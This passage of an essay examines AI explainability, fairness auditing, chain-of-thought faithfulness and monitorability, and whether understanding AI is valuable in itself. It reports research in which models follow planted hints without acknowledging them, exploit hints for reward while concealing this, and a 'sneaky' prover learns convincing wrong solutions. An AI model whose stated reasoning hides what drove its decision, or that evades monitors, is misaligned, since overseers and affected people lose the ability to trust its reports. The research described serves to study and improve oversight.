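Muralidharan and Savulescu also draw on a real case, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports that, at that level, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker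 to get the same help.

The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health systems used that prediction as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But they spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

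Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that the case shows how little transparency achieves. The researchers could learn how the algorithm calculated expected costs, but this did not tell them whether it was helping the right people. To decide that, someone has to say what the extra care is for. If it should go to the patients with the greatest need, the algorithm was treating Black patients wrongly. If it should go to those who would benefit most, the answer depends on whether cost is a good guide to benefit.

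They are right that no description of the algorithm could settle what the care was for. But Obermeyer and colleagues stress how much they gained from access. Outsiders can often document a disparity, they write, but without an algorithm's training data, prediction method and objective (what its developers trained it to predict), "we can only guess as to the actual mechanisms". They compared scores with medical records and found that Black patients were sicker. They could explain the disparity, and see what needed to change, because they knew the algorithm predicted cost.

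Justifiable AI might have given a doctor some warning, because it would be hard to justify the claim that a patient with five chronic illnesses needed no extra help. But the algorithm was unfair in how it treated one group compared with another, and a justification about a single patient would rarely reveal that.

### Discrimination behind good reasons

An audit would catch the bank that refused Sam, because its arguments use two different thresholds. With a few changes to the example, an audit of the arguments would find nothing. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants have middling credit scores, and a sensible banker could approve or refuse any of them. The network approves 70 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black ones. The other model justifies every refusal by the low score and every approval by a strength that outweighs the score, such as large savings or a long career. No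 two applicants have quite the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so an auditor could read all 200 arguments without finding two that conflict.

The auditor would do better to compare the approval rates and then find out what caused the difference. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* includes an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. They suggest creating two patient profiles that differ only in a detail related to ethnicity, such as the name, to see whether health professionals recommend different treatments. An auditor could do the same with loan applications. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, since there is much more to ethnicity than a name.

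An auditor can run this test without reading the network's weights, so Muralidharan and Savulescu could accept it as the external monitoring they recommend. But the test measures what the network responds to, which they consider the wrong thing to track. They also argue that a procedure is not unfair just because the network uses race or facts linked to race, since past injustice has made race a predictor of repayment. They accept that the results of such lending may still be unfair.

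Muralidharan and Savulescu also make the bolder reply that fairness depends on the banker's reasoning. Imagine a bank that refuses everyone with a score below 700 and gives that as its reason, while its network applies a hidden cutoff of 710 to Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. The two consider this procedure fair because the banker applied one standard to everybody. Their view is plausible when the hidden cutoff affects nobody, but much less so for the 200 applicants, where some Black people missed out on loans they would have received if they had been white, even if the banker sincerely believes every argument she read.

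The same problem arises even when no prejudice is involved. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the network may refuse the loan because of the error, while the other model produces a justification based on a short credit history. Whenever the stated reasons could support either decision, some other factor determined the outcome, and the applicant may have a legitimate complaint about that factor.

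### Who should give the reasons?

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, agree that justification matters more than explanation but are much warier of leaving justification to a machine. They say that people should generally write the justifications, because facts about the world can't determine which moral principle should take priority. A model could learn what most people think is right, but most people can be wrong, as they have been about slavery.

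Their model for justification is an appeals court. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, not what really moved the trial judge, who may not know herself. In the same way, a patient low on a kidney waiting list needs to hear how the hospital weighed need, age and the chance of success, and whether it ignored race. A list of the variables that influenced the score would not justify the patient's place on the list.

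Babic and colleagues value justification partly as a check on power, since officials who have to give reasons expose them to criticism. They also think it shows respect to people who lose out and gives society a chance to stop and think. They acknowledge that a justification can be an "opiate for the masses", and say we may want to reconsider it if its only purpose is to pacify people.

Two of their examples suggest that how a decision was caused matters more than they allow. They imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is transparent, and fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They rightly conclude that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. But people would be right to stop trusting this algorithm because they had learned how it worked, and a plausible justification of each patient's position might not have mentioned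 the car. In a footnote, they also admit that an appeal judge should care if the trial judge took a bribe. A biased network is a similar exception, and probably far more common than a bribed judge.

### What the system actually relied on

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also want AI systems to give reasons, but specifically the reasons that actually contributed to the output. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager filling a senior post, ranks April, a Black woman, among the top three candidates. The hiring system, which an independent watchdog has accredited as reliable, leaves her out.

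Herbert can't tell whether the system is biased against Black women or is responding to something he missed, for instance that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without more information, his choice will be arbitrary. He could go by which of them has been right more often, but Baum and colleagues point out that he and the system may have equally good records, and that it is hard to establish whether anyone picked the best candidate. They also argue that if Herbert rejects April without being in a position to know about the bias, he is not morally responsible for discriminating against her, even though he made the decision.

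If the system reports what it relied on, Herbert can work out why its decision differs from his judgement. It may have different information about a fact, such as how much experience April has, which he can check. Or it may have the same information but weigh it differently. If the explanation cites her old college, her hobbies and her postcode, he may realise that together these reveal her race.

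Justifiable AI could leave Herbert worse off. If the network marked April down for her race, the other model might still write a sensible paragraph about how long such candidates tend to stay, and Herbert would probably defer to it. In Dave's case, though, the true account of what influenced the recommendation was misleading and the independent argument was helpful. Which kind of reason someone needs depends on whether the proxy is harmless in that case, and they usually don't know that in advance. It would be safest to give Herbert both, clearly labelled, so that he doesn't confuse an argument that the decision is right with an account of how the system reached it.

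The kind of reason Baum and colleagues want is harder to supply, because a network may have nothing inside it that corresponds to a human reason. They suggest approximating its behaviour with a simpler model, as LIME does. Such approximations can still expose a fault, like the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting". If another classifier labels a photograph "wolf" because there is snow in it, a good argument that the animal is a wolf would hide the mistake. The idea that an AI system has reasons at all is controversial. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend it in *The Reasons of AI Systems* on the ground that we use these systems because they work so well for us.

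### When an explanation is worth having

Robbins doubts that explanations of AI systems do much good, whatever reasons they give. In 2019 Robbins argued that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother but not why she started dancing. Likewise, a lender should explain why it refused a loan, but a program that flags a suspicious card payment need not explain why, because the customer can confirm the payment.

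Robbins also describes a "catch". An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. But if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that we may know which factors should count without knowing how much weight each should get. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and an admission test, and use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. People can also recognise an unacceptable consideration without a full list of acceptable ones. A loan officer who reads that the network marked someone down for being short will know something is wrong.

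Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, so the doctor has no ethical need for an explanation, though researchers might still learn something about cancer from one. This argument is weaker when the program classifies a mole as harmless, because the doctor may then see no reason to do a biopsy.

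Nobody can verify that a hiring program has found the best candidate, because the people it rejected never do the job. We therefore need to examine the considerations behind its choice. But Robbins thinks post-hoc explanations fail here too. Using one is like asking an outside committee to guess how the hiring committee made its choice without speaking to its members. The model may also rely on patterns that no human concept captures, including ones we would find unethical if we understood them. Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value and that people should avoid black boxes where they need explanations.

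That goes too far, because people can sometimes check an explanation by changing an input and running the model again, as Buijsman noted in the case of the £200 rise in income. If the check confirms that a network penalised someone for their postcode, the lender has good reason to withdraw the decision. But Robbins is right that a harmless-looking explanation can't rule out problems in the system.

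### Understanding what?

The claim that trust depends on comprehensibility is incomplete until we say what people should understand. A lender could help people understand at least four things, and each gives them grounds for trusting something different.

| What people understand | Example | What it can give them grounds to trust |
|---|---|---|
| What the network relies on | It gives weight to postcodes | That it will treat new applicants in an acceptable way, or that it won't |
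| Why a decision is right | The applicant's debts already take up most of her income | This decision |
| How testers evaluated the network | They compared its predictions with what borrowers later did | Most of its decisions about similar people |
| How the lender behaves | It corrects mistakes and compensates people for them | The lender |

Muralidharan and Savulescu make a good case for the second row. A doctor or an applicant who faces a single decision is usually helped more by the reasons for or against it than by an account of the model. An applicant who can confirm that her debts are too high doesn't need to trust the network about her own loan. But her explanation doesn't show how the network treats other people, so a regulator checking for discrimination needs a different one.

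## Does a readable explanation from a language model show how it reached its answer?

A readable explanation from a language model doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer. The model can explain a loan refusal clearly and sensibly but leave out the factor that decided it. In experiments, researchers have added a hint to a question, seen the model switch to the hinted answer, and found no mention of the hint in its written reasoning. An explanation can still be good evidence of the model's reasoning, especially on tasks the model couldn't do without writing out the steps.

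### Why models write before they answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the text so far through its network to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats. If it writes "debts take up 60% of her income" before giving a decision, that sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It lets a model store an intermediate result and use it later, as people do with pencil and paper. Companies train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers.

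Rewarding a language model for good answers doesn't ensure that its explanations describe how it reached them. Suppose an applicant's postcode leads the model to favour refusal before it has written anything. It may then write a paragraph about her short credit history because refusals in its training data usually came with similar paragraphs. She would understand the explanation without learning that her postcode mattered. The explanation would be comprehensible without making the model transparent, whereas publishing a model's 70 billion weights does the opposite. Her credit history might still justify the refusal, but the explanation would not be faithful, meaning that it would not describe how the model reached its decision.

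### Planting a hint

Asking a model whether its explanation is accurate only produces more text of the same kind. Researchers instead ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

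influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. For instance, they attributed an answer to an expert or arranged the example questions so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause.

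In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint and tested whether the models acknowledged using them. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

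Young then tested 12 models with published weights on 498 academic questions, without a hint and with each of six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the model's size.

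| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had found this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

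The reasoning acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning may therefore reveal suspicious influences more often than ordinary ones.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For the hint about the professor, the overall rate was 53.9% when the judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion, and 97.3% under a second method that counted any mention of the professor.

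Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. If any small change of wording flipped 6% of answers, a third of them to the hinted option, then about 600 of the 10,276 cases would have been coincidences, and reasoning that left out the hint would have been accurate. Still, no model always acknowledged the hint under either method.

Explanations can be faulty even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that reached answers through clearly illogical steps without acknowledging it. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for such steps in its own earlier reasoning, it flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed one, but wrongly flagged 40 others.

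### What the user gets to see

Most users read a model's final answer, which may reveal less than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its answers contained such words.

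Young searched for words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons and are more likely to turn up in a long chain of thought than in a short answer. The true gap between the two may therefore be smaller than the one measured. Young suggests that the gap comes from training that rewards only the answer, rather than from intentional deception.

Companies don't always let users read the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May 2026 OpenAI provided only summaries, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A loan applicant who reads a summary has to hope both that the summary is faithful to the chain of thought and that the chain of thought is faithful to the network. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat Young's test on a model whose reasoning they can't read.

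### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network spreads its calculation over many parts at once, so any explanation in ordinary sentences must leave a lot out. A loan officer who says "your debts are too high" also leaves things out, but she may still be describing her reasons accurately.

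The hint test, run on three small models, marked at least 80% of the influenced cases as unfaithful. One follow-up test on those cases replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed, which would mean that the text had affected it. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many of the set-ups, and in 60% in one. Another test altered a model's parameters to make it unlearn a single step of its reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

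Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the hint about a professor, one model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. They take the improvement over a single attempt as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each attempt has a probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

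1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has only a 13% chance of revealing the hint, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will reveal it. A person who read only one explanation would miss the hint 87% of the time. For the other two kinds of hint tested, extra attempts made little difference.

Their other main finding is harder to dismiss. They used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning, and found that some of the effect did so even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Suppose a note in a loan applicant's file hints that the bank should refuse her. The model writes at length about her short credit history, says little about her savings, and ends with a refusal. The one-sided reasoning helped cause the refusal, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the note had made it one-sided.

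*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) usefully distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. The text about credit history may describe the steps accurately but omit the reason. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. But if an applicant wants to know whether her postcode counted against her, an incomplete explanation helps her no more than an unfaithful one.

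### When the model needs to write the steps down

Written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it may have to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem. If it has to write out figures to calculate an applicant's repayments over 20 years, those figures are probably the ones it used. But it can judge whether the applicant "seems reliable" without writing anything first, so its explanation may have played no part in that judgement.

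OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* supports the idea that written reasoning is informative. It tested monitors, which try to detect particular features of a model's behaviour, and found that those that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were more informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, and warn that developers could lose it through how they build and train models.

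In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied what might cause such a loss. Companies train a model to predict text before they train it to reason, and researchers use perplexity to measure how well it predicts. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity could do more without writing out their reasoning, and that some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how informative the reasoning is, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor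 by reading it.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. A task that forces one model to write out its steps may therefore not force its successor to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally, from pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

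### Training a model to be readable

Developers can train models to write more clearly, but a clearer explanation isn't necessarily a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

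Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models together. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the first role and incorrect ones in the second. In each round, they added the latest sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same tricks stopped working.

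In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplied 15 by five to get 75. A hurried reader could easily miss the mistake in the first step.

As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, which were easy to follow but more often wrong. The main human experiment used 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgements, so it is fairly strong evidence about readability under time pressure. In a smaller pilot with design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which suggests the same training can produce more convincing errors.

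Training for readability limited the gain in accuracy, an effect the researchers call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model rewarded for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%, which would mean that the original model was right about 40% of the time.

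The verifier's ability also mattered. When it used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions, but these were hard to read too. Training a model so that experts understand it might similarly do little to help laypeople understand it.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solved the problems, and the other, the "translator", rewrote the solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues had used. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The translator also kept the solver's wrong answers, so about 440 of the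 rewritten solutions were wrong.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the original solution. A translator could meet that standard with an entirely new argument. Kirchner and colleagues state explicitly that a legible solution lets people check an answer, whatever reasoning the model used to find it. That may be enough for a maths problem, but it is less useful for loan decisions, partly because this training requires known correct answers, which a lender rarely has for the people it refused.

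*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes another approach, which rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. If a lender's model refuses half of all applicants, someone who hasn't read its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If reading the reasoning lets them predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information. This training improved monitoring in all three of the models whose reasoning had become less informative. In other models, it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

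A language model's written reasoning can predict its decision without revealing the cause. For example, if a model that assesses loan applications always refuses an applicant after writing that their credit history is short, that explanation would predict the refusal perfectly, even if the model wrote it because of the applicant's postcode.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a network instead of the words it writes. A technique called the logit lens takes the numbers from partway through the network's calculation and converts them into words, as if the calculation had ended there. Zaman and Srivastava used it to trace hint-related ideas that were missing from the written reasoning. Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to read information from these numbers. Young cites Boppana and colleagues, who used probes to show that models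 often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that has little effect on it.

Such methods come closer to the mechanism than a chain of thought does, but they have limits. A probe may find information about an applicant's postcode inside the network even if the network never uses it for the decision. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the part that represents the postcode and see whether the decision changes. The results can also be very complicated, and few people have the training to interpret them. An auditor might establish in this way that the postcode affected a refusal, but the applicant would still need someone to explain the finding and would have to trust that explanation.

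## Is understanding good in itself or only as a means to trust?

If understanding an AI system is good only because it leads people to trust the system, then anything else that leads to as much trust can replace it. A lender could publish its network's record, hire a respected auditor, or send applicants empty explanations like the ones in the diet app, and no applicant would need to understand the network. The objection has three premises:

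1. Understanding is good only because it produces trust.
2. If something is good only because of what it produces, then whatever produces the same result equally well is equally good.
3. Other things can produce trust equally well.

The second premise is close to a definition of instrumental value, if we ignore differences in cost, and the experiments with empty explanations give the third some support. The first premise is therefore the best one to challenge. Maya Krishnan made a broader version of the argument in 2020. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Krishnan considers interpretability a means to ethical and trustworthy AI, and recommends focusing on those goals because there may be other ways to reach them.

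### Two meanings of "good in itself"

People use "good in itself" for two ideas that Christine Korsgaard separated in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). One distinction is between ends and means. A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about. The other distinction is about the source of a thing's value, which is intrinsic if it comes from the thing itself and extrinsic if it comes from somewhere else.

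The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may have final value, meaning that it is worth keeping for its own sake rather than as something to write with. But this value is extrinsic, because an identical pen that Lincoln never touched would be worth much less. Similarly, a lender's explanation might matter for its own sake when the lender gives it to the person it refused, although the same words would be worthless if they appeared by chance in an unrelated text.

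Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds that people can value something neither for its own sake nor as a tool. Rudolph, for example, values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) similarly distinguishes objects that matter ultimately from those that contribute value to something larger. Explanation might contribute to respectful treatment in this way, as part of it rather than as a separate cause.

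Most writers on AI use "intrinsic" to mean what Korsgaard calls final value, and the Encyclopedia considers this usage justifiable because it is well established.

### The case for understanding as a means

Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, deny that explainability is a value in itself. They are responding to the claim that good AI is explainable AI, and to the stronger one that only explainable AI is good. They point out that explanations are not always useful, appropriate or wanted. For example, a passenger whose train is about to leave does not want to hear how the ticket machine checks for fraud.

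*Explanation needs and ethical demands* sorts the purposes of explanation into four kinds: developing AI (for example, by debugging it), doing research with it, satisfying its users, and meeting ethical, political or legal demands. A lender's engineers might need an explanation to develop its AI, while loan applicants might need one for ethical or legal reasons, and the same explanation would rarely suit both.

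Something valuable only as a means can still be a duty to provide. Car makers must fit brakes, for example, even though brakes are only a means to stopping. In *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) ask when an explanation is ethically obligatory as well as when it is helpful. They agree with Robbins that many AI systems need no explanation, but they don't think we can sort decisions in advance into those that need one and those that don't, because the need depends on who is explaining what to whom, and in what setting.

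If explanations are a means to an end, we should be able to say how much a given one is worth. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* suggests describing the task as a decision problem, in which someone must act without knowing all the facts and a scoring rule measures how good each action would be. Suppose a refused applicant thinks there is a 40% chance that her card balance was the reason. Clearing it would cost her £500 in money and trouble, and the loan is worth £1,000 to her. Without an explanation, clearing the balance has an expected value of 0.4 × £1,000 − £500, or −£100, so she leaves it alone. With a faithful explanation, she clears it only if it was the reason, for an expected gain of 0.4 × £500, or £200. The explanation is therefore worth £200 to her, or nothing if she has already decided not to borrow.

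Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, puts the view in a general form. Someone with a given epistemic end, which is an end concerning what people believe or understand, ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. Researchers on explainable AI are accordingly looking for instruments that

produce explanations of topic t for stakeholder s to achieve goal g

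For the refused applicant, t might be the reasons for the refusal and g might be a successful appeal. These ends can form a chain, which Buchholz calls a cascade. For example, an explanation may be a means to understanding, and understanding may be a means to appealing. The designer starts from the final end and works backwards.

An explanation can be useful for one goal but not for another. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. That gives her something to contest. But Buchholz cites the criticism that such statements are poor guides to future action because they ignore how one change causes others. If she reaches £45,000 by changing jobs, she may lose any advantage the network gave her for long employment.

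### The soothing falsehood

Buchholz's principle is about choosing means and takes the ends as given. If the only goal is trust, the right means is whichever one produces trust. Buchholz also uses "explanation" for whatever explanation methods produce, even if it wouldn't count as a proper explanation. So a letter that gives a false but soothing explanation could fully achieve the goal.

The instrumental view can exclude the letter only if it gives explanations a better goal than trust. Buchholz describes Anne, who wants to hold only true beliefs. She thinks a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. A comforting story about her salary might make her trust the bank, but it would not give her a true belief about the refusal. *AI and the Value of Explanations* (Robinson, 2024) excludes the letter by definition, because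 it requires an explanation to give its audience a justified understanding, not just a feeling of understanding.

The choice of goal can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose a lender's network recommends loans to 100 people, of whom 70 can afford them and 30 can't. After a soothing explanation, all 100 accept. After a faithful one, 65 of those who can afford the loan accept, and 25 of those who can't decline. The soothing explanation is better if the goal is trust, since 100 people accept rather than 70, but the faithful one is better if the goal is well-placed trust, since 90 people decide correctly rather than 70.

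Few people would, on reflection, want the 30 to borrow money they can't repay. The goal should therefore be well-placed trust. This changes the objection but doesn't refute it. A soothing letter can no longer replace understanding, but a careful audit or a long record might, because either can show whether the system deserves trust.

### Is trust worth more than reliance?

It is also unclear why we should aim at trust at all. An applicant who merely relies on the network because of its record gets the same loan on the same terms as one who trusts it. Arnon Keren has asked, about trust in general, what trust itself adds if people can act exactly as they would if they trusted someone and get all the same benefits. Patrizio (2023) tries to solve this puzzle in *Trust's Meno problem*. The name comes from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates wonders what makes knowledge better than a belief that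 merely happens to be true.

Patrizio borrows an example from Duncan Pritchard. We value a good coffee machine because it makes good coffee, but if two cups are equally good, it doesn't matter that one came from an excellent machine and the other from a bad machine that happened to work well. In the same way, if trust is good only because it leads to cooperation, it adds no value where people already cooperate without it.

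Patrizio, drawing on Hawley, answers that to trust someone is to compliment them. Claire manages a bar and has equal reason to trust her two assistants, Lilith and Angie, but she trusts only Lilith with important matters. Even if Lilith gains nothing from this, Claire has a good opinion of her that she doesn't have of Angie. In another example, Simon runs a laboratory and believes, out of prejudice, that only the men will complete their tasks. He hides this perfectly and treats everyone alike. The women still lack something the men have, and they would have reason to object if they found out.

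The examples are persuasive about people, and Patrizio limits the claim to well-placed trust between people. Because a neural network can't receive a compliment, trusting it has no advantage, on this account, over relying on it for good reasons. Trusting the lender's staff might have an advantage, but complimenting them would be an odd reason to demand understandable AI.

The coffee example poses more of a problem for the value of understanding. If understanding is valuable only for the well-placed trust it produces, as a coffee machine is for its coffee, then an applicant who already has well-placed trust, thanks to an auditor, has no use for it.

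### Other uses of understanding

People who already trust a system may still need to understand it for other reasons, such as contesting a decision. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman discusses a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer to let people challenge an algorithm without knowing its reasoning. A refused loan applicant would suggest a different dividing line between approvals and refusals, and testers would compare it with the lender's. Buijsman replies that nobody is sure where the current line lies if the system is opaque. The applicant could show that some other system would have approved her, but not what the lender's system got wrong.

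Engineers need to understand a system to correct it. Often they can only retrain a faulty network on more or different data and hope the fault goes away. Buijsman mentions research at Anthropic that isolates the parts of a network responsible for particular outputs. Engineers can then alter those parts directly, though not always with the effect they intended. Understanding also matters for responsibility, as Baum and colleagues argued with their example of the manager who couldn't tell why a hiring system had left out a strong candidate.

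Learning is the hardest of these ends to achieve without understanding. *On the ethical and epistemological utility of explicable AI in medicine* (2022) argues that explicable systems help medical science progress by learning from practice. Suppose a hospital's system predicts a disease from a sign that no doctor has noticed. An audit can show that the predictions are accurate, but the doctors will not discover the sign until someone understands what the system is doing.

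We may be able to achieve each of these ends, except learning, without understanding. Krishnan holds that we can detect discrimination by comparing results for different groups, without explaining the model. A lender could have a person reconsider every contested refusal from the beginning. But the lender would need a different substitute for each purpose, and understanding might be the most efficient way to achieve several at once. The first premise of the objection is therefore false, though we have so far found only instrumental value in understanding.

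### Worth having for its own sake

Mathematicians want to understand proofs that a computer has already checked, which suggests that people sometimes value understanding for itself. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, includes understanding alongside knowledge and wisdom. The list is weak evidence that understanding is good in itself, because it also includes power, adventure and a good reputation.

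Some epistemologists, such as Pritchard, have argued that understanding something is an achievement, and that achievements are worth having for their own sake. This is plausible for understanding a theorem or the causes of a disease, but less so for understanding why a network gave an application 41 points and not 43, even if that takes a week to work out. And even if understanding is good in itself, it doesn't follow that a lender has to provide it, since lenders have no duty to teach their customers other things worth understanding, such as Sanskrit grammar.

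In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) gives a reason that concerns AI more directly, namely that unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. Colaner offers three arguments for the intrinsic value of explanation, from participation, knowledge and actualization. Colaner holds that each argument succeeds independently of the others and that this intrinsic value adds to the usual instrumental benefits.

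All three ideas apply to loans to some degree, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Someone who can't follow how a lender decides can fill in the form and wait, but can't really take part in the process. Taking part has instrumental value if it matters because it changes decisions, but if it matters even when it changes nothing, that is probably because leaving people out is disrespectful. Actualization, the development of a person's abilities, seems a weak reason for explaining a loan decision, since working through a three-line scorecard develops very little. Knowledge comes closest to being good for its own sake, because people reasonably want to know the truth about what shapes their lives even when they can do nothing about it.

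If a refused applicant asks "why?" simply because she wants to understand the decision, a false answer will not satisfy her, even if it makes her feel better. If she later discovers that it was false, she will say that she never got what she asked for, because she only felt that she understood.

"Dehumanizing", though, describes how an institution treats someone. If that is what is wrong with unexplainable systems, then explanation gets its value from a relationship, which makes it more like Lincoln's pen or Rudolph's ring than like a theorem.

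### Reasons between people

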